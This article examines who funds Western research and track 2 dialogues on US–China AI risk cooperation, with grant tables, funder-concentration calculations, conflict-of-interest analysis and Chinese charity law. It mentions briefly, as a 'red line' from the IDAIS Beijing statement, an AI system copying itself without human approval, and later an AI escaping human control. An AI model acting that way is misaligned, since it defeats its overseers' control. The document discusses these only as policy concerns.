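# Philanthropic funding of US–China AI engagement research and its independence

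## What US–China AI engagement research is, and what independence means

US–China AI engagement research consists of studies and dialogues that examine Chinese views and policy on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), with the aim of helping the United States and China, or a wider group of countries, cooperate. Most of it dates from after 2017, when the Chinese government published a national plan for developing AI. A small number of philanthropies that want to prevent an AI catastrophe pay for much of the Western work, and critics have asked whether that money influences the findings. This criticism can mean that too few funders pay for the field, that the research favours answers those funders would like, or that the research is wrong about China, and any one of these could be true without the others.

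### Products, producers and payers

Most of the field's output is written reports. Researchers read Chinese laws, technical standards, company documents and speeches, sometimes interview people in Beijing or Shanghai, and judge how seriously Chinese officials and scientists take a given danger. Other groups, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the DigiChina project at Stanford University, have translated many Chinese policy documents into English. A translation is as useful to an official who wants tighter export controls (US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China) as to one who wants a treaty.

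A track 2 dialogue is a meeting of experts without official authority, held to inform governments. Diplomats call talks between the governments themselves track 1. The organiser of a track 2 meeting picks the participants, who are typically retired officials, professors and company researchers. The organiser also settles an agenda with a partner in the other country and finds the money for the venue, flights and interpreters. Participants usually speak on condition that nobody quotes them by name, and some brief officials when they get home. Those briefings seldom leave a public record, so outsiders have trouble tracing what a dialogue achieved.

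The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, has produced joint public statements. The meetings began near Oxford in October 2023 and continued in Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. In Beijing, the participants recommended "red lines", things that no developer should let an AI system do, such as copying itself without human approval. In Venice, they described AI safety as a global public good and asked governments to cooperate on it. These statements are good evidence of what the Chinese scientists who signed them will say in public, but much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's position.

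The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs IDAIS, researches AI governance and advises other non-profits that share its mission. Concordia AI publishes English-language surveys of AI safety research and policy in China. A contributor's biography on the Singapore Conference on AI's website describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise (SCAI (2025)). Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, so the field's Chinese and Western organisations overlap in personnel. At the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Matt Sheehan leads a project on how China makes its AI rules. The Brookings Institution, also in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Smaller groups at universities and think tanks do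 the rest of the field's work.

Several of the funders are safety-oriented philanthropies, which give money to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. Longview Philanthropy, in London, advises wealthy donors and also makes grants. Coefficient Giving and Longview grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose where giving does the most good, and Tallinn has long supported some of the same causes.

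Officials, legislative staff, AI companies and journalists read the field's work, and not only in the West. China Daily, a newspaper that the Chinese state runs, covered a Brookings discussion in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Three senses of independence

People who disagree about whether a grantee (an organisation or person that receives a grant) is independent often have different things in mind.

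Researchers have editorial independence when they choose their own methods and wording and can publish without the funder's approval. A grant agreement can guarantee this, and readers can check the terms if the agreement is public.

Financial independence means not relying on a single funder. It is a matter of degree, and can be judged by what would happen if the largest funder left. A group that gets 15 per cent of its income from that funder would drop a project or two, while one that gets 80 per cent would probably close. The funder can influence a dependent group without threatening to leave, because both know what the group would lose.

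Independence of purpose means not sharing a goal with the funder. The Safe AI Forum gives its mission as driving "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks", and a safety-oriented philanthropy could have the same mission. This is not improper, since people who set up an organisation to reduce a danger naturally seek donors who worry about the same danger, as cancer researchers go to cancer charities. The shared goal matters when a study bears on whether that goal is achievable. If Chinese officials care little about catastrophic AI risk, coordination with them loses much of its point, and so does an organisation that exists to promote it. But a funder that wants to avert a catastrophe is badly served by falsely encouraging findings, because they would lead it to spend money on the wrong plan. The goal alone is not enough to determine which of these pressures is stronger.

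Suppose an institute of five researchers gets $800,000 of its $1 million budget from a foundation whose aim is to avert AI catastrophe. The grant agreement gives the foundation no right to see drafts, and nobody there asks to. The institute's director left a government job to pursue the same aim. Her team reports that Chinese regulators take the danger of losing control over AI seriously. The report has full editorial independence. It lacks financial independence, because without the foundation the director could afford perhaps one of the five researchers. It also lacks independence of purpose, because she shares the foundation's aim and would do so even if the foundation did not exist. If a critic raises the funding and she replies that nobody at the foundation touched the text, her reply is true but addresses only editorial independence. Adding four more funders with the same aim to share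 the cost would give the institute financial independence but not independence of purpose.

### Conflict of interest, bias and error

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest that could affect a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. It concerns the researcher's situation, so anyone can establish it from accounts and a curriculum vitae without reading the research. Bias is a systematic tilt in one direction, which usually shows only across many judgements. Error is the gap between a particular claim and the facts.

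A hypothetical example shows how conflict of interest, bias and error differ. Suppose 40 per cent of senior Chinese officials who deal with AI privately regard loss of control as a serious danger. Twenty research groups with the same funder estimate the share, and their estimates average 55 per cent, a bias of 15 percentage points. One of these groups may still estimate exactly 40 per cent, and so be right despite having a conflict of interest and belonging to a biased literature. Another group, with no conflict of interest and an unbiased method, may estimate 25 per cent because it happened to interview an unusual set of officials. In real cases nobody knows the true figure, so a test for bias usually has to compare researchers with different funders.

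The distinction is easy to miss in public argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on American laboratories to slow frontier AI development. According to the Trivium China Podcast, an opinion article in China Daily dismissed this as a "self-serving bid for profit". Amodei does have a conflict of interest, since Anthropic sells AI, but that does not show that the interest shaped his reasoning, much less that he is wrong about the danger.

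On the same programme, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, argued that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Trivium advises businesses and investors, whose interests differ from those of a philanthropy worried about catastrophe, so her argument is modest evidence that this view does not depend on safety-oriented money. The evidence is only modest because she presumably reads many of the same Chinese documents as the philanthropies' grantees, and a firm that sells guidance on Chinese policy has its own reasons to present Beijing's rules as worth studying closely.

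### The official dialogue of 2026

Bias in this research matters most when the two governments are discussing AI risk. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to establish a new one. The Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reports that the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September for trade talks that included AI. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this a first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

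Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House announced two results on 25 September: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, but China's foreign ministry used the ordinary term when describing the same agreement, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In that article, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

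The announcement did not say what counts as an incident or what each side would tell the other. Participants in track 2 dialogues have had years to think about such questions, and there is some sign that people near the official process listen to them. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduced a commentary on the November agenda from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster. The commentator had spoken to core participants in US–China track 2 dialogues, third-party organisations that move between the two countries, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The commentary proposed that the governments agree on a common scale for grading AI risks, settle which incidents each must report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. This is evidence of contact, but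 it does not establish that the negotiators took any item from the unofficial talks.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent explained the American purpose to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that organises track 2 dialogues. He wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

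US and Chinese negotiators have to guess how sincere the other government is about AI risk, and engagement research is one of their few sources of evidence. American officials may make concessions in return for promises that mean little if the research overstates Chinese concern, or miss an achievable agreement if they discount sound research because of who funded it. The same judgement is also relevant to export controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met again.

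Whether the November exchange took place is unconfirmed. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

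A leaders' meeting is different from the working-level dialogue that the two governments had announced. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the dialogue's date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, Caixin ran *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two governments should discuss next, with a caption that still gave the timing only as November. No other outlet is known to have reported the exact date, and no published account of a session on that day has come to light.

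## Who funds the research, and how concentrated the money is

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Jaan Tallinn account for about nine-tenths of the known grants to three Western producers of engagement research: the Safe AI Forum, Matt Sheehan's project at Carnegie, and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Their share of funding across the whole field is probably lower, because both publish many of their grants and other donors may not. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, for instance, has had different funders.

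### Disclosed grants

Sheehan's project has had two grants from Open Philanthropy. The 2025 grant was for $443,732 over two years, according to *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025), a page published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The page mentions earlier support in March 2022 but gives no amount. An entry also titled *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* in Longterm Wiki, an online database that copies funders' grant descriptions, puts the 2022 grant at $597,717, also over two years. If both grants ran from the month of the award, neither covered the year before April 2025, so Carnegie either spread the 2022 grant over a longer period or had another source for part of the work.

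The Safe AI Forum has had at least three funders. Open Philanthropy reports two undated grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's "work on AI policy". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page records $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for the forum's IDAIS meetings, and the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $580,000 from Tallinn for the forum itself. The $580,000 was to go to FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit that was then the forum's fiscal sponsor, meaning an established charity that handles money for a project without charitable status of its own. The two Tallinn entries name different recipients and came through different procedures, so they are almost certainly separate grants. The third funder is the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, whose money came from the computer company Hewlett-Packard. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence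 Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

Tallinn decided on his two grants in different ways. The $500,000 came through the fund's Initiative Committee, where Tallinn and two advisers discuss possible grants with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each one. The committee approaches groups it wants to support instead of taking applications. Because the voters are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether any of them had a connection with the dialogues. The $580,000 came from a competitive round with twelve reviewers, six of whom let the fund publish their names. Each reviewer estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn chose how much weight to give each reviewer, and software turned the estimates into grant amounts, which he could then adjust.

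The reviewers sat on three panels: a main panel, one concerned with fairness and one concerned with freedom. The main panel recommended nearly all of the Safe AI Forum's money, $545,000, and the other two recommended none. The fairness panel recommended half of the Oxford China Policy Lab's $219,000, which suggests that the lab appealed to reviewers with somewhat different priorities. Tallinn provided the money in both cases.

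Several larger organisations that work partly on China share two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) $2.5 million in unrestricted general support in 2024. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists GovAI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a technology and security centre at RAND, a US research organisation that has long advised the government.

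Some of the 2025 sums are matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The fund introduced them partly to make recipients more independent, but they also make the totals less certain. Only $60,000 of the $756,000 for GovAI did not depend on matching. At a one-to-one match, GovAI would have to raise $696,000 from other donors to collect the rest.

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
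|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Carnegie | March 2022 | $597,717 | International AI governance research led by Sheehan | Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Carnegie | April 2025 | $443,732 | International AI governance research led by Sheehan | Good Ventures |
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | Undated, two grants | $1,167,513 | Work on AI policy | Open Philanthropy |
| Tallinn | Safe AI Forum | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
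| Tallinn | Safe AI Forum, through FAR.AI | 2024 | $580,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Packard | Safe AI Forum | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS | Packard Foundation |
| Packard | Safe AI Forum | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS | Packard Foundation |
| Tallinn | Oxford China Policy Lab | 2024 | $219,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tallinn | Oxford China Policy Lab | 2025 | $719,000, including $239,000 in matching pledges | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
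| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Tallinn | GovAI | 2025 | $756,000, including $696,000 in matching pledges | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tallinn | RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | 2025 | $1,022,000, including $22,000 in matching pledges | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tallinn | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2024 | $183,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
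| Tallinn | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $572,000, including $300,000 in matching pledges | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tallinn | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2025 | $311,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The amounts from Tallinn's two competitive rounds are recommendations, and the fund warns that some of the grants may not be made. GovAI, RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Oxford Martin initiative study many topics besides China, and none of their grants is specifically for work on China, so counting those grants in full would overstate spending on engagement research. A complete list of funding for AI policy work that touches on China would also include Open Philanthropy's support for RAND and for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose launch it financed in 2019.

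The Safe AI Forum, Sheehan's project and the Oxford China Policy Lab have together received or been promised about $4.7 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for 47 per cent of that, Tallinn for 43 per cent and Packard for 10 per cent. These are small sums for the donors. The forum and the lab accounted for about 4 per cent of the $19 million recommended in Tallinn's 2024 round, and the lab for 2 per cent of the $34 million in 2025. Either group could lose several researchers if Tallinn cut his giving by an amount that was minor for him.

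Carnegie, by contrast, is a large institution with an endowment and many donors. It would easily survive losing Open Philanthropy's money, but Sheehan's project might not. The work therefore looks more dependent on that money when measured against the project's budget than against Carnegie's, but Carnegie's grant descriptions do not give the project's full cost.

### The Safe AI Forum's effective number of funders

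Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's share of a total. The index is 1 if a single funder pays for everything and 1/*n* if *n* funders give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

The Safe AI Forum's disclosed grants come to $2,697,513. Open Philanthropy's share is 43.3 per cent, Tallinn's 40.0 per cent and Packard's 16.7 per cent. The calculation is:

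0.433² + 0.400² + 0.167² ≈ 0.187 + 0.160 + 0.028 = 0.375

1 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 2.7

With three funders the effective number cannot exceed 3, so the forum's known money is spread fairly evenly among very few donors.

Without Tallinn's $580,000 grant, the shares would be 55, 24 and 21 per cent, the index 0.40 and the effective number 2.5. Including the grant makes the forum's funding look less concentrated because it brings Tallinn's contribution closer to Open Philanthropy's, but it also raises the two safety-oriented donors' combined share from 79 to 83 per cent. Counting these two donors as one makes sense when measuring how much of the forum's money comes from people who want to avert an AI catastrophe, and the effective number then falls to 1.4.

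No donor list or tax return from the forum has been found, and undisclosed gifts could raise or lower the effective number of donors. A $500,000 gift from a new donor would raise it to 3.4, while the same amount from Open Philanthropy would lower it to 2.5. A $5 million gift from a new donor would lower it to 2.1, because that donor would then supply about 65 per cent of the total.

Adding up several years of grants also hides changes in how much the forum depended on each donor. Both of Tallinn's grants date from 2024 and Packard's from 2025 and 2026, so the forum may have relied on one donor in a given year much more than the combined shares suggest. Tallinn's 2025 list does not include the forum. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says the fund expected to announce its next main round in September 2026, but no results have been found.

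### Dialogues with other backers

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the clearest exception to the pattern. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation with funding the dialogue's meetings. Neither organisation grew out of effective altruism. The investor Nicolas Berggruen founded the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles, and the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest founded Minderoo with Nicola Forrest.

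This is also one of the longest-running dialogues in the field. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026) counted 14 rounds since October 2019. Participants have discussed how each country uses AI in its armed forces, and Brookings reports that they agreed humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also begun a glossary that lists each government's published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" side by side.

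Safety-oriented philanthropies do not pay for all US–China dialogue on AI. Their share is harder to determine because Brookings gives no amounts, and counting even one dialogue of ordinary cost could lower it considerably. If each of the 14 rounds had cost $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $2.8 million, slightly more than all the Safe AI Forum's disclosed grants. Adding that to the $4.7 million for the forum, Sheehan's project and the Oxford lab would reduce the combined share of Open Philanthropy and Tallinn from 90 to 57 per cent.

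This counterexample has limits. Brookings named its two funders in the spring of 2024, after the ninth round, and they may not have paid for the five rounds that followed. The dialogue is also mainly about military AI. Research on whether Chinese officials fear losing control of advanced AI is closer to the concerns of safety-oriented philanthropies, which may well pay for a larger share of it.

Packard broadens the donor base a little. It listed its 2026 grant for the dialogues under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", a much wider field than catastrophic AI risk, but the grant's stated purpose was to help scientists reduce risks from AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports that Packard and Tallinn have both contributed to a research fund connected with the AI industry. AI companies founded the Forum to work on the safety of advanced systems, though a separate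 organisation, Meridian Prime, administers the fund.

### Shared staff, boards and events

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive, then co-chief executive. In 2024 he left its staff to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie but kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board. He said he left because he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his part in funding decisions. He also said Sheehan's expertise on China was one reason Carnegie appealed to him.

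For a time, Karnofsky was both Sheehan's colleague and a director of the organisation that had funded Sheehan's project. His appointment at Carnegie is unlikely to explain the funding, because Open Philanthropy first supported the project about two years before he arrived, and his own research there was on dangerous AI capabilities, not China. The 2025 grant came through a request for proposals on AI governance. No public evidence has emerged that Karnofsky took part in that decision, and it is unclear whether he was still on the board at the time.

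The Carnegie Endowment's biography of Holden Karnofsky now describes him as a former visiting scholar. It discloses his past work at Open Philanthropy, his marriage to the president of Anthropic, and his financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. It does not mention his seat on Open Philanthropy's board or Open Philanthropy's grants to Carnegie.

The Safe AI Forum has a similar connection with its former host, FAR.AI. The forum became an independent non-profit in 2025, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Tallinn's 2024 round recommended $383,000 for FAR.AI's own work, separately from the money for the forum. New organisations often keep someone from their old host on the board for continuity. Here, the forum's board includes the head of an organisation with the same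 donor and, in FAR.AI's own description, an overlapping mission.

The research groups also organise events together. The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* describes a workshop held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, Carnegie and Concordia AI alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The first three have had money from Open Philanthropy or Tallinn. Researchers who attend the same workshop hear the same Chinese speakers and may form the same mistaken impression. If their later reports agree, those reports count for less than the same number of independent ones, because they could share a source of error. This would be true even if each group had a different funder.

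No public list of Concordia AI's funders has been found, and Concordia AI does not appear in Tallinn's published lists for 2024 or 2025. Its founder has a professional affiliation with GovAI, but this does not show that GovAI's donors support Concordia AI. The organization also has to work within Chinese limits on foreign money.

Funders also give to other funders. Tallinn gave Longview Philanthropy $700,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee, and the fund recommended another $522,000 in its competitive round that year. Both sums were general support, so Longview could spend them on its own staff instead of making grants. Still, a research group funded by both Tallinn and Longview would have one funder that partly depends on the other.

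### Funders' stakes in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part, so the field's two largest known donors have both had a financial interest in a leading American AI company. Those investments do not show what either man holds now, or whether he would keep any profit or give it away.

A donor's financial stake in Anthropic could affect China research differently from the donor's charitable aims. An investor may gain if export controls hold back Chinese competitors, and may lose if an international agreement slows AI development everywhere. A purely financial motive would therefore favour research that presents Chinese promises as unreliable, while a donor who hopes for international coordination has a reason to prefer research that finds them reliable. The same person can have both motives, and the size of a shareholding does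 not show which is stronger.

Tallinn also funds work other than dialogue. In 2024 he gave the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls.

### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's founders and staff could soon give far more than the field's present donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes had estimated that each owned about 1.8 per cent of the company. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, Transformer put each pledge at about $5.4 billion and all seven at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in total.

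A thousandth of that would be about $38 million, or eight times the disclosed grants to the Safe AI Forum, Sheehan's project and the Oxford lab. The money is not certain to arrive, because it depends on Anthropic's share price, on when the founders can sell and on whether they keep their promises. Nobody knows how much of it might go to research on China. Employees may also give. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

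Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Tallinn and Longview have also given money to its publisher, Tarbell. This funding gives little reason to doubt the estimates above, which anyone can recalculate from the company's valuation and the founders' shares. It gives more reason for caution about the article's account of where the money is likely to go, since Transformer could benefit from more safety-oriented giving.

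Hundreds of new donors might choose different recipients from Coefficient Giving, and a group that lost one grant could apply to someone else. How much this improved financial independence would depend on who decided where the money went. Coefficient Giving now invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Transformer expects Longview and similar advisers to attract Anthropic money as well. If a hundred Anthropic employees all gave through Coefficient Giving, recipients would still depend on that one organisation's decisions.

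The new donors would also have much of their wealth in the same company. Suppose ten Anthropic employees each gave a tenth of an institute's budget. By the usual formula the institute would have ten effective funders, but a collapse in Anthropic's share price could make all ten stop giving in the same year. They would share an interest in policies that affect Anthropic, including export controls and any US–China agreement on advanced AI. A commenter on an effective altruism forum, quoted in Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

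Many of the likely donors come from the effective altruism movement, as the present ones do. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Anthropic's employees may still disagree with the company and with one another, and people who have already sold their shares have less reason to protect it. On the evidence so far, the pledges would probably give engagement research more donors and much more money, but they would also tie it more closely to Anthropic and do little to broaden its funders' aims.

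## Why Chinese AI safety groups have few domestic funders

Little of what Anthropic's staff give away is likely to reach independent AI safety groups in China. Chinese law makes foreign grants hard to accept, and no Chinese counterpart to Coefficient Giving has emerged. In October 2026 Nick Corvino, who has lived in Beijing, argued in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". He thinks the lack of money holds the field back more than any lack of concern about AI. He met people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but apart from poorly funded doctoral study, there were only a handful of jobs.

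If Corvino is right, the small number of independent safety groups in China is weak evidence of how much Chinese people worry about AI. But money could also be scarce because few rich Chinese people worry about it. Corvino himself notes that one or two interested billionaires could fund a sizeable field. He relies partly on personal acquaintance and off-the-record conversations. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that the available figures do not show how much independent groups receive.

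### The Charity Law and the overseas NGO law

Chinese charities multiplied after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and a series of corruption scandals followed. The 2016 Charity Law clarified their legal status, tax incentives and fundraising rules. In return, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino dates that clause to the 2016 law, but EconoTimes reports that a 2023 amendment added it. If EconoTimes is right, the clause cannot be the reason no large independent funder of AI safety appeared before 2023, though the supervision rules might be.

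The Chinese government still wants private money for schools, health care and poverty relief, but it does not want charities to become independent centres of political organisation. An AI safety group may come close to being one, because its findings often imply that the government should regulate something differently.

The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, requires foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to register a representative office in China or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner. The police oversee the system. Money for temporary activities must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. A foreign NGO that uses neither route may not work in China or pay anyone to work there on its behalf.

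A Californian foundation that wanted to give $300,000 to four independent researchers in Beijing would probably look for a partner that the authorities accept, such as a university, because opening an office under police oversight would be a lot of trouble for one grant. The university would file the project and hold the money, and it could refuse a sensitive topic or pull out halfway through. If the researchers had registered as a charity, the Charity Law would also require them to disclose their finances and answer to government supervisors. Neither the Charity Law nor the law on foreign NGOs bans the grant, but the researchers could have complete editorial independence from the foundation and still need the goodwill of a university and several officials.

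Corvino expects Beijing to refuse large foreign donations to Chinese organisations even if it fully accepts the case for reducing AI risk. The experience of other non-profits supports this forecast. He cites Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting 80–90 per cent from domestic sources in the years after the Overseas NGO Law.

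Those percentages do not show whether the non-profits ended up richer or poorer. A group with a budget of 10 million yuan, 85 per cent of it foreign, would have to raise its domestic income from 1.5 million yuan to 8.5 million to reverse the proportions and keep the same budget. If its domestic income stayed at 1.5 million, the proportions would reverse only if its total budget fell to less than 1.8 million. A charity that runs schools might raise the extra money, because Chinese donors like to support education, but an AI safety group would have more reason to fear that its budget would shrink.

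### Who gives in China, and to what

Corvino puts donations to Chinese charitable organisations at about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. The Chinese total agrees with *Giving China 2024*, in which Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimated donations of money and goods at 151 billion yuan. The table shows Corvino's totals and percentages, with dollar amounts calculated from them.

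| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion |
| From companies | 77% (about $16 billion) | 7% (about $39 billion) |
| From individuals | 22% (about $5 billion) | 67% (about $373 billion) |
| From foundations | No separate figure | 19% (about $106 billion) |
| Billionaires | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion |

American billionaires own about four times as much as Chinese billionaires, but American donations are about 27 times as large, so a lack of rich people does not explain the difference. The gap is widest for individual donors. American individuals gave about 80 times as much as Chinese individuals, while American companies gave two to three times as much as Chinese companies. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's grants both depend on personal fortunes, and this kind of giving is especially scarce in China. The figures may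 exaggerate the scarcity, since some wealthy Chinese people probably give through their companies.

Corporate donations could create a conflict of interest. The companies with the most reason to care about AI safety are those that build AI, so a safety group that accepted their money might have to judge its donors' products.

Chinese donors also prefer established causes. In 2023, health received 37 per cent of donations, education 25 per cent and scientific research about 10 per cent, or 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion). Nobody has published how much of the research money went to AI safety. One per cent of it would be $20 million, more than four times the disclosed grants to the Safe AI Forum, Sheehan's project at Carnegie and the Oxford China Policy Lab over several years. China's charitable sector is large enough to support many independent safety groups if donors chose to and the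 authorities allowed it.

For comparison, Corvino's own rough estimate is that Western philanthropy spends $250–600 million a year on AI safety. He predicts that this will pass $1 billion next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The estimate covers all AI safety work, of which research on China is a small part.

### State institutes, networks and paid services

China's largest AI safety institutions belong to the government or have its backing. They include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry; TC260, a committee of the national standards body; and two research laboratories, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Lab. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to possible partners for foreign AI safety institutes, recommends all four, along with an institute at Tsinghua University, so foreign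 officials who follow its advice will mostly meet people paid by the Chinese state.

Safety is not the main purpose of any of the four. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. It also develops its own AI models, the InternLM family, so its safety researchers have to compete for resources with colleagues working to make AI more capable.

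State and university money has nonetheless supported a growing amount of research. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 20 of the 28 main research groups it identified were at universities. But China lacks organisations outside the state that can pursue unpopular questions. Corvino argues that a young researcher in the West can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any leading AI company considers important. Chinese state institutes are more hierarchical and put more weight on credentials.

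China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), also depends on its participants' existing employers. Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy. Corvino describes CnAISDA as a network of people who already worked for such institutions, with no budget or staff of its own. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

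DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found little information on CnAISDA's website when the association launched. Concordia AI reported that CnAISDA claimed government backing but that no official had yet publicly endorsed it. Because the cost of CnAISDA's safety work is spread across its members' payrolls, total spending is hard to work out. It is also easy to count the same people twice, since a visitor who hears one view from CnAISDA, Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy may have heard it from overlapping staff who all depend on the state.

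Other Chinese organisations earn fees for safety work. A company must file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a filing that includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The model must also give acceptable answers to many sensitive questions. Start-ups face the same requirements as Alibaba, so vendors on the shopping site Taobao and more formal testing firms sell them help with the filing.

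Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, which suggests steady demand, but the customers mainly need to show that a model will not say anything politically unacceptable. They have little reason to pay for research on whether a future system could escape human control.

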